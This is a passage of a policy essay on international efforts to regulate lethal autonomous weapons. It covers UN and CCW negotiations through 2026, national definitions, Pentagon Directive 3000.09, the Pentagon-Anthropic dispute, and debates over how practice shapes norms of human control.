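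In both cases practice helped to create the norm, as Bode and Huelss would expect. But the practice was restraint, it was public, and campaigners and governments repeatedly told one another what it meant. This is quite different from crews coming to accept, without discussion, that they have only a short time to veto an attack.

### A campaign before the casualties

Opponents of autonomous weapons began organizing early, in 2009, when Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who was studying how norms begin, described the debate in Duck of Minerva's *Field Reports* (2012). The committee and Article 36 wanted a complete ban, while a network of ethics centres was still considering whether to regulate the weapons instead. The emergence stage also included a norm entrepreneur on the other side, the roboticist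 Ronald Arkin, who was promoting the weapons as a way to make war more humane.

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and in April 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London. Some of its leaders had worked on the landmine ban. In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss the subject, which is very fast for diplomacy. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, had more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries when it addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

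In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven Guiding Principles. The parties affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them and cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine. They also agreed that the technology should not be treated as if it were human. Russia and the United States accepted all eleven principles, which they could do because the principles prohibit nothing and do not define how much control a person must have. Campaigners could treat the principles as the start of a norm, even though accepting them did not require a defence ministry to change its plans.

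At the 2021 review conference, supporters of a treaty failed to get a mandate to negotiate one. They then took the matter to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a single state can't block a decision. Stop Killer Robots recounted that 70 states issued a joint statement in 2022, and that in October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new law, with Guterres asking states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The General Assembly has passed a resolution on the subject every year since. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all members, votes some weeks before the full Assembly does.

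| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | What supporters asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A UN report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Completion of the Geneva text "with a view to future negotiations" |

In October 2026 the First Committee voted again on autonomous weapons, this time with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Anews reported that the ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

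These counts do not show a cascade. Support was already above 160 in the first vote and has hardly moved since. Small changes mean little, because some delegations miss one of the two votes. In 2024 the total rose from 161 to 166 within a month, and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists the five additional yes votes as Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The request in the resolutions, however, has grown from a report to talks to negotiations. If about the same number of governments keep voting for stronger texts, their support has probably deepened.

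A yes vote also commits a government to very little. The United States voted in favour in 2023 but has opposed a binding mandate in Geneva. Several of the main producers of weapons with autonomous functions did not vote in favour. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as abstaining. Of these, Israel makes the Harpy, Turkey the Kargu-2 and Russia the AK-630M.

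### What 128 states agreed in September

The Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. It met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it as governments commented. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

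The agreed elements include the definition, the requirement of human control, ways to reduce risks during a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility, according to the United Nations transcript of the chair's presentation the following week. The chair called this "a monumental result". The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide the next steps by consensus.

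Even after the cuts, the text was the most detailed on the subject that these states had ever accepted. WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported that Belgium had warned earlier in the year against a "consensus spree" in which delegates would keep cutting paragraphs. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome was well below its expectations. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

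American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Had the requirement survived, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name would have fallen short of a written standard.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw considerable advantages in the weapons and no convincing reason for new prohibitions. Austria replied, in effect, that another mandate to discuss would settle none of the open issues, and asked for a mandate to negotiate.

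### Five days in November

The conference that had to choose between these positions met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the next morning. In a statement published beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Guterres asked delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

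A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening on the Monday. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blamed Russia. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, so delegates did much of the work in private. On the last day, Egypt, which has signed the convention but never ratified it, protested loudly that several states outside the treaty had no seat in the talks.

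Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a Geneva group that campaigns for binding rules, followed the wording through the week. His account, Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, is openly partisan but is the most detailed one published.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
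| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version after four in the morning. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews reported.

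The loss of "negotiate" probably matters less than the loss of "protocol", because diplomats also use "elaborate" for writing treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, also against strong opposition, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the Geneva group does not know whether it is writing a treaty or a list of recommendations, and any of the 128 parties can block a decision on this.

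This is still a small step forward from the previous mandate. The group's task in 2023 was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (restated in United Nations, 2025), whereas it must now produce the instrument itself.

### Who resisted, and who called it a success

Cyprus Mail reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters. The reports differ on how the opponents behaved. Løvold treats the United States and Russia as partners who both got what they wanted. Diplomats told The Guardian, whose report RBC-Ukraine summarised, that the Russians had dragged out the talks and not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everybody could accept. Both accounts could be accurate, because the United States did not want a binding mandate either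 and had less need to obstruct one while Russia was doing so.

The same summary lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. It reports that China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. So the split did not simply follow military power or alliances. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

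The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. He said the next two years would clarify which weapons humanitarian law already prohibits and which ones states could regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could be viewed pessimistically. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year. Nakamitsu insisted that a binding instrument was still possible, and regretted that the procedural dispute had kept states from reviewing how they apply the convention's existing rules.

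The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. It still wants them to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, complained of two more years of delay. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Cyprus Mail that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

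That diplomat's verdict seems about right. Supporters kept the subject under discussion and gained a slightly stronger mandate for the expert group, but nothing they gained obliges a state to change a weapon.

### Why the campaign has struggled

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier, successful ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They predicted trouble because the campaign had borrowed a strategy from those successes that did not suit its subject. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon with new software, and nobody can see it from outside, so campaigners cannot hold it up at a press conference as they can a mine. Armed forces also expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers.

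Another problem was the campaigners' choice of argument. They often warned that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, which may be true of today's software but becomes a weaker objection if the software improves. Rosert and Sauer therefore argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that campaigners should put human dignity first, on the grounds that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, however accurately it does so. The disadvantage is that a loss of dignity is harder to show in a photograph than a child's injuries, and some governments will not accept that a death caused by a machine is less dignified than one caused by an artillery shell.

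Stop Killer Robots has since moved partly in this direction. It now defines its demand by function instead of by type of machine, asking for a ban on systems that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and for restrictions on the rest. The outcome in Geneva was still disappointing, which suggests that the framing was not the main obstacle.

Carpenter looks at the earlier step of how a problem becomes a campaign. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014) she argues that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, and that they judge a proposed issue partly by how it would fit their other work and their relations with one another, not only by how much harm it involves. Sharkey and his colleagues made little headway on autonomous weapons while they were mostly academics writing to one another. Once Human Rights Watch took up the issue, other organisations followed within months.

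Her theory explains why the campaign began in 2013 and not in 2009, but not why governments then hesitated. It may help explain that hesitation indirectly. If an issue needs support from gatekeepers who became prominent by campaigning against landmines, the new campaign is likely to adopt the landmine strategy, including the parts that Rosert and Sauer think are unsuitable.

In *Norm Antipreneurs and Theorising Resistance to Normative Change* (2016), Alan Bloomfield complains that scholars had studied people who promote norms, known as norm entrepreneurs, much more than people who resist norms, whom he calls antipreneurs. Antipreneurs usually have the easier job because they can win by preventing change, while entrepreneurs have to persuade many governments to accept something new. Bloomfield places creative resisters, who mostly defend the existing rules but accept some change, between the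 two.

Russia fits the first description closely. It maintains that existing law is enough, it objected to individual words until the last hour, and it told the preparatory meeting that discussing the subject in any forum other than the CCW would be counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW. The United States looks more like a creative resister, since it was prepared to accept a text that did not bind it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch criticised an American proposal to spend five years agreeing a mandate, and pointed out that states have negotiated whole treaties in 15 months.

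Of these explanations, Bloomfield's best accounts for what happened in November. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a protocol on Tuesday and could not do so on Saturday, although no state had changed its view of dignity or the nature of software. Yet a veto did not prevent a landmine treaty, because its supporters left the convention and wrote it elsewhere. Supporters of the protocol could do the same now, and the General Assembly is an obvious place. Some observers and former officers already recommend a separate process.

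Supporters of new rules may have stayed in the CCW so far because of what they would lose by leaving. Britain called it "uniquely suited" to the work, and several governments that say they want new rules also want the main military powers to take part. Jeff Sherman offers a deeper reason for the resistance in *Fighting in the Future Tense* (2022), a dissertation on why the United States develops autonomous weapons despite growing moral objections. He argues that the norms of international institutions conflict with those of the security cultures of armed forces. If so, American officials who resist a treaty are following a different set of norms, and a campaign that treats them as merely self-interested may be answering the wrong argument.

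### A norm, or only a majority?

By number of states, support passed the tipping point long ago. More than 120 states had called for negotiations by October 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024). That is over 60 percent of UN members, almost twice the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink would begin to expect a cascade. The 95 or more supporters at the review conference made up about three quarters of the convention's parties.

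The states that matter most have not followed. The United States, Russia and Israel are critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because a ban on autonomous weapons could not achieve much if they kept building them. China and Ukraine are critical too, and their reported openness to a protocol is the most encouraging sign for the campaign. But a government can support a protocol more comfortably when it expects another state to block it. China has also previously proposed a definition of unacceptable weapons so narrow that it would have covered hardly any existing weapon, and Ukraine is developing autonomous functions as fast as it can.

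People in Geneva tend to conflate two standards. The first is that humans should keep control of autonomous weapons, which nearly every government, including Russia's, now accepts. A delegate who argued in public today that a machine should decide alone would seem strange, but in 2012 Arkin could propose something quite close to that at the centre of the debate. Campaigners can claim much of the credit for this change. The second standard is that states must accept binding limits on these weapons. A large majority of states supports this, but the states it most needs to bind do not recognise it as a norm.

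A vague norm may still have consequences. In 2021, STM stopped advertising its drone as autonomous, although no treaty required it to. The history of landmines suggests that a treaty without the major powers can discourage even some countries that don't join from using a weapon, but that the effect is uneven and can wear off. Violations of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to prove, because a mine leaves a crater and fragments that investigators can identify, whereas a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one that a person guided.

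Campaigners themselves worry about practice. Before the conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged governments to open negotiations "before these systems become entrenched in military practice". She wanted governments to set a norm deliberately because she expected practice to create one if they didn't. The expert group will make its recommendation in 2028, after armed forces have had two more years to get used to whatever they are using by then.

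## Has practice or deliberate rule-making moved states further?

The practice-based and entrepreneurship accounts both predict that governments would by now endorse human control in general terms, and that armed forces would resist limits on weapons they already use. They differ on what happens when a proposed rule would restrict an existing weapon.

If practice leads, we would expect governments to write rules around the weapons they own and accept the amount of control those weapons allow. If advocacy leads, we would expect governments to at least sometimes change or give up a weapon because somebody has persuaded them it falls short of a standard, as many did with landmines. A simpler explanation is that powerful states accept rules that don't disadvantage them and block the rest. This explanation makes much the same predictions about old weapons as the practice-based account, but not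 about weapons that nobody has used yet or people who own no weapons.

| Question | If practice leads | If advocacy leads | If interests decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do rules treat weapons long in service? | They accept the control these weapons allow as the standard | Some of the weapons have to change or go | They spare those that powerful states own |
| How do rules treat weapons that nobody has used yet? | They compare them with familiar ones | They can ban them in advance | They leave powerful states free to build them |
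| What do people without such weapons think of them? | They find them normal too | They judge them by the argued standard | They would gladly restrict them |

### Two ways to spare a weapon

A government that wants to protect a weapon can propose a definition that leaves it out. It can also accept a definition that includes the weapon but ask for no more human control than the weapon already allows. China, Russia and Britain have relied mainly on the first approach, whereas the United States has relied on the second.

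In 2018 China proposed to count a weapon as autonomous only if it was lethal, worked without human control during its whole task, could not be stopped once started, attacked regardless of conditions or targets, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict them very little. China's own loitering munitions, some of which can reportedly identify and locate targets, would fall outside the ban. Bode and colleagues think China worries mainly about technologically advanced rivals exploiting autonomous weapons. A ban this narrow would hardly restrain the United States either, but it lets China side with the supporters of a treaty without giving up its own weapons.

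Russia has argued that autonomous weapons belong to the future and that the debate about regulating them should exclude existing highly automated systems. Yet, as Bode and colleagues point out, its delegates have also cited experience with existing systems as proof that autonomy makes weapons more precise.

Britain's strict definition, which covers only machines that understand "higher-level intent", had a similar effect. According to Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, it probably allowed the defence ministry to say that it neither operates nor plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Britain could give this assurance without changing anything about Phalanx.

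The American definition is much broader. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) states that officials developed it after considering existing weapons. Another American submission explains that officials surveyed their own forces' practice and meant the definition to describe weapons such as Aegis and Phalanx, which had been "employed for decades without controversy".

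That description of Aegis is generous, since the *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner, was an Aegis ship. An American official could reply that the crew was at fault, not the system. But then the weapon's uncontroversial record depends partly on investigators having blamed the crew, which is what Bode and Watts object to.

American delegates have also presented Aegis and Phalanx as models of how people and machines should work together. This is the clearest support that any national position gives the practice-based account, because officials treated what crews had been doing for decades as a standard for what is proper. It is less helpful for determining whether practice or interests explain the position, since the United States owns the weapons it was praising.

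The positions compare as follows. The entries on air defence for China, Britain and the expert group are inferences from their definitions.

| Who | What counts as autonomous | Existing air defence | Human control required |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Only weapons with all five features | Left out | People can suspend the weapon at any time |
| Russia | Weapons of the future | Left out | Each state decides on forms and methods |
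| Britain, in its older doctrine | Machines that understand higher-level intent | Left out | Varies with the context |
| United States | Weapons that select and engage targets once activated | Included, as a model | "Appropriate" judgement, which varies with the context |
| ICRC | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | Included | Enough to predict and limit the effects, with no people as targets |
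| Expert group, 2026 | Systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without an operator's intervention | Included | Enough to comply with existing law |

The ICRC owns no warships, so its views are a better test of the interest-based explanation. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A Phalanx gun shooting at missiles could meet this condition, as could a Harpy attacking a military radar. The best-known autonomous functions already in service could therefore largely continue under the ICRC's proposal, provided that users could predict and limit their effects. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had also accepted Phalanx in 2020. The interest-based explanation does not easily account for these positions, because neither organisation would lose anything by condemning these weapons.

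But the ICRC also gives a reason for tolerating air defence weapons. A missile will still be a military object when the weapon strikes, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon. The ICRC's tolerance extends only to cases where this reason applies. Existing practice and the ICRC's reasoning therefore both support accepting air defence weapons, so acceptance alone does not show which of the two led to it.

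### What the 2026 text covers

The expert group's definition, now the working definition of 128 states, is a changed version of the Pentagon's, which American officials based on their own weapons. Sari (2026) compares the two definitions, which closely resemble each other. Practice has therefore influenced the vocabulary of deliberate rule-making, but not yet how much control people must have.

Governments could have protected their weapons by choosing a narrower definition, and some tried to. On the last day of the talks, the chair put on record that the group had considered and rejected defining these weapons by the purpose of their design or by their primary function. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". The choice is most important for loitering munitions. Under a definition by primary function, a manufacturer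 could have argued that its drone was excluded because it was primarily a remotely controlled weapon, even if its software let it attack alone.

Britain's part in this was unexpected, given its older doctrine. In September 2026 it proposed keeping the word "can" in the definition, as another delegation recalled in a United Nations transcript, and that wording also makes capability the test. Public negotiation may have changed Britain's position, or Britain may have decided that a broad definition would do little harm if the obligations attached to it were weak.

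The definition leaves out some familiar weapons because it excludes any that attack a target or "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. The Pentagon has a similar category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which includes some "fire and forget" missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Armed forces have used such missiles for decades. The chair narrowed the exclusion by explaining that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group themselves, for example as a particular formation. If a commander orders a weapon to find any tank in a valley, the weapon counts as autonomous because "tanks" is a class, not a specific group.

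American officials had already made nearly the same distinction. In a statement to the expert group, the United States (2020) described a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank, and autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter and find a tank by itself.

Software that proposes targets to people also falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* says that an autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support tool in its capacity to select a target without human intervention, but adds that delegates paid strikingly little attention to what selecting a target means. Under that definition, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name a program proposes is the one who selects the target.

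In September 2025, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and other treaty supporters wanted to drop the word "lethal", because the laws of war do not divide weapons by lethality and a weapon can also destroy objects or injure people. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair kept the word and added a definition of it.

A government can easily accept a broad definition if the accompanying rules require nothing new, and several governments made sure that they didn't. Before the text was final, Turkey put on record that the paragraph on human control does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection". That fairly describes a close-in gun in automatic mode. Turkey thus accepted a definition that covers such guns, but interpreted the requirement for human control so that crews would not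 have to operate them differently.

Some clauses in the drafts were stricter on paper. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) would have barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. States could have kept a minimum number for training and countermeasures, but would have had to destroy these afterwards. However, each government would have judged its own weapons, and it seems unlikely that one would declare that it could never lawfully use a weapon it owned.

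Drafts from May and December 2025 would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. By July 2026 the draft no longer contained this restriction, and it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC asked for both the restriction and a ban. Its proposed ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is close to the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC was borrowing from a rule that many governments already accept, as the landmine campaigners had done.

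Neither limit would have affected established practices. Air defence crews fire at missiles and aircraft, the Harpy attacks radars, and nobody has confirmed that a loitering munition has attacked people on its own. If states cared only about the weapons they were used to, they could have accepted both limits and given up little. Instead, they kept open an option that, as far as anyone knows, they had hardly used. The interest-based explanation predicts this, while the practice-based account does little to explain it. Campaigners could not prevent it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and many of them must have known how much was missing from it.

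### The Pentagon's rule for its own weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its first call for a ban. Officials had started drafting the directive long before that call, so the campaigners can claim little credit for it.

The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its development and again before the armed forces receive it. The directive does not prohibit any weapon, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. The directive also exempts several kinds of weapon from that review, and the department revised the list of exemptions in January 2023.

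| Exempt from senior review | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised autonomous defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them, against objects only | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised autonomous defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against objects only | No | Yes |
| Non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as some forms of jamming | Yes | Yes |

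The exemption for defending bases and ships describes Phalanx and the C-RAM guns almost exactly. The department reviewed what its crews were already doing, judged it acceptable and reserved the extra scrutiny for weapons that would reduce human control further. The practice-based account predicts that a rule would have this kind of content.

It fits less well with Bode's claim that the norm "is not intentional". Officials surveyed the practice, discussed it and published their conclusion, which anyone can criticise. An unplanned practice may have come first, but the United States, at least, has had a deliberate rule since 2012.

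The exemption added in 2023 is the best real example of the spread that the practice-based account predicts. The older exemption has a strong moral justification, because a crew that cannot react in time will die. That justification does not apply to an empty ship. Suppose a crewed ship and an uncrewed one each mistake an airliner for a missile and fire at it. Both endanger the passengers, but only the crewed ship does so to save the people on board. The department nevertheless treats the two kinds of defence alike for senior review.

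Military need explains part of this, since empty ships face the same fast missiles and an enemy would sink them if it easily could. The exemption also removes only one safeguard, and the department must still test the weapon, review its lawfulness and allow for appropriate human judgement. But officials first accepted this arrangement to protect people, and it now protects equipment too. It would be useful to know whether anyone in the department asked if the original reasons still applied.

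American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. That is reasonable, since a torpedo and a surveillance drone need different supervision. But because the department decides what each context requires, it can hardly ever violate its own standard. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original directive, notes that the revision added bureaucracy to support the senior review. This gave the reviewers better procedures but left "appropriate" as flexible as it was in 2012.

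Interests can explain the directive too. Commanders do not want weapons that shoot at the wrong things, and the department can change a rule it wrote for itself. But interests alone do not predict which weapons the department exempted. It could have exempted any weapon it hoped to build, including one that attacks people, but it exempted roughly what it already had.

### Who decides what a machine may do?

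A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested the same words in 2026. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and his department later gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

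Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on 26 February that today's AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. He wrote that weapons that can do this might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate the terms of operational decisions.

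The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit, and the department formally did so in early March. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling addressed how much control a person should have over a weapon.

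Anthropic resembled a norm entrepreneur in that it stated a standard publicly, gave reasons and accepted a considerable loss, but the standard was modest. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to defending democracies, and the company did not ask the Pentagon to stop using Claude to help choose targets while a person gives the order. Anthropic set its limit just beyond what armed forces were already known to be doing, as the ICRC and the Pentagon had also done. In each case, the argument was mostly about the next step rather than existing practice. That supports the practice-based account better than anything the two sides said about autonomous weapons.

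The break itself is easier to explain by interests, above all by authority. If Parnell's statement was accurate, the department did not want to do what Anthropic's terms forbade, yet it preferred to lose the supplier rather than accept those terms. It had a serious argument that in a democracy elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander cannot plan an operation around software whose maker may object to the mission. Anthropic could reply that a company may decide what it sells, especially if it knows better than the buyer how often the product fails.

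OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and published part of the wording. The agreement bars the department from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes that policy itself, and its main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate judgement but does not specify when a person must approve an attack. The promise's meaning therefore depends on the department's practice. Bode told Ruigrok in April 2026 that the United States was turning back towards deregulation and putting increasing pressure on companies that try to set such limits.

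### Changing the routine on purpose

Bode's policy note of May 2025 argues that the standard should come from policymakers' explicit ethical choices, not from an "un-reflective build-up of practices". Applying her four recommendations to the supervisor of a close-in gun shows what they would involve.

1. **Clarify what each person is there for.** In six seconds the supervisor can't correct the machine's classification, but she may be able to stop the gun if she already knows that a friendly helicopter is returning. The navy would have to write down that she is an emergency brake, and name somebody else who is responsible for correct identification.
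2. **Map where people can exercise judgement and where they cannot.** Most of the judgement would turn out to lie with the officers who choose the firing zones and decide when to switch on automatic mode.
3. **Decide whether the balance is acceptable, according to the risk.** Automatic mode might be acceptable on the open sea during a war but not near an airport in peacetime.
4. **Design for the way people and machines affect each other.** Researchers on human-computer interaction know a good deal about how people supervise machines, and Bode thinks armed forces use too little of it.

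The recommendation on acceptable risk raises the hardest question but doesn't answer it. A navy could complete the exercise and still keep the six seconds. But someone would have decided that six seconds was enough, and would have to defend that decision after an accident. An inquiry could no longer clear everyone by finding that the crew had followed its training.

*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025), a report prepared with Bode, turns this approach into a list of practices. The researchers consulted 47 people, including current and former soldiers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners, through surveys, interviews and two workshops. They grouped the answers into eight themes, including training, testing, accountability and the possibility of human intervention, and traced these through nine stages in the life of a military system, from the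 plans before development to review or retirement.

Several of the practices the report suggests are stricter than anything governments have agreed. The report opposes reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval", which is all that many air defence supervisors have. Its definition of human agency includes being able to deliberate and decide in time, but a supervisor with six seconds to act can hardly deliberate. Other suggested practices would be easier to adopt, such as displays that let users notice when a system is not working as planned, or having people at different stages check one another's decisions.

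Despite its name, this map of practices collects what knowledgeable people think armed forces should do, rather than what armed forces actually do. For example, an instructor who recommends cross-checking in an interview may run a course that has no time for it. The researchers chose the participants for their expertise, and all took part voluntarily and in a personal capacity. The report does not give the number of soldiers among them.

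The project is a kind of advocacy aimed at engineers and instructors instead of diplomats. It assumes that standards come from practice, as the practice-based account holds, and its success would show that people can also shape practice on purpose. Air defence gives some reason to think this is possible. After the *Vincennes* disaster the US Navy changed its displays, and after the Patriot shootdowns the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire. But both changes came after people had died and had the support of someone who could order them, and a toolkit has neither that shock nor that authority behind it.

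If armed forces act on their interests, they will adopt the recommendations that make weapons work better, such as testing and training, and neglect those that slow weapons down. This is fairly easy to check because several of the practices, such as limiting the tasks a system may perform, would show up in doctrine and rules of engagement. Bode does not expect practice to be enough. She told Ruigrok that she still hopes for binding law, but that ministries, trainers and industry would have to implement it.

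### How practice and argument work on each other

Deliberate rule-making has changed what governments say more than what their crews do. Russia now calls human control important, and in September 2026 Britain supported a broader test than the one in its old doctrine. No government is known to have withdrawn a weapon, or given an operator more time, because of the talks in Geneva. Military practice has had more influence than rule-making on how much control people have, and on which weapons seem too ordinary to argue about.

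Practice and deliberate rule-making interact when a rule uses a vague word like "appropriate". The people who apply the word are mostly engineers, trainers and programme managers, who start from what the last weapon allowed. Years later an official can cite the result as proof that the standard works, as American delegates did with Phalanx. A vague rule may therefore strengthen the influence of practice, because it gives a routine the authority of a principle without requiring anyone to test the routine against that principle.

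Enemark shows how a weapon's design can satisfy almost any wording of this kind. If a person can hand the weapon's critical functions to software by flicking a switch, it is under human control whenever anyone inspects it but can be free of that control a moment later. He thinks human control over such a weapon is less meaningful because people can give it up so easily. A rule about design would cover this problem, unlike a rule about the amount of control during an attack.

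Debate also affects practice, because people have to defend what they used to take for granted. For example, American officials wrote their definition to describe their own weapons, and others adopted it partly because it was broad. As a result, an international text now covers Phalanx, and an Austrian delegate can ask how Phalanx crews exercise the control that the text requires. This would have been difficult in 2018, when Russia was insisting that existing weapons did not belong in the discussion.

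Turkey's reservation about self-protection puts on record its right to continue a practice, which means it no longer assumes that nobody will object. Campaigners can count this as progress, because Turkey has now made an explicit claim that others can dispute. But the reservation may also entrench the practice. If no delegation contests it, Turkey can later say that it stated its reading openly and met no objection, which is a stronger position than having kept quiet.

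Bode and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the success of new principles would depend partly on how far they engage with the norms that practice has already set. The expert group has two years to work out an instrument, and it could engage with those norms by discussing what control a close-in gun crew actually has and whether that control is good enough only for shooting at missiles. Governments that own such guns have reasons to avoid this discussion, and so do treaty supporters, who would rather not frighten those governments off.
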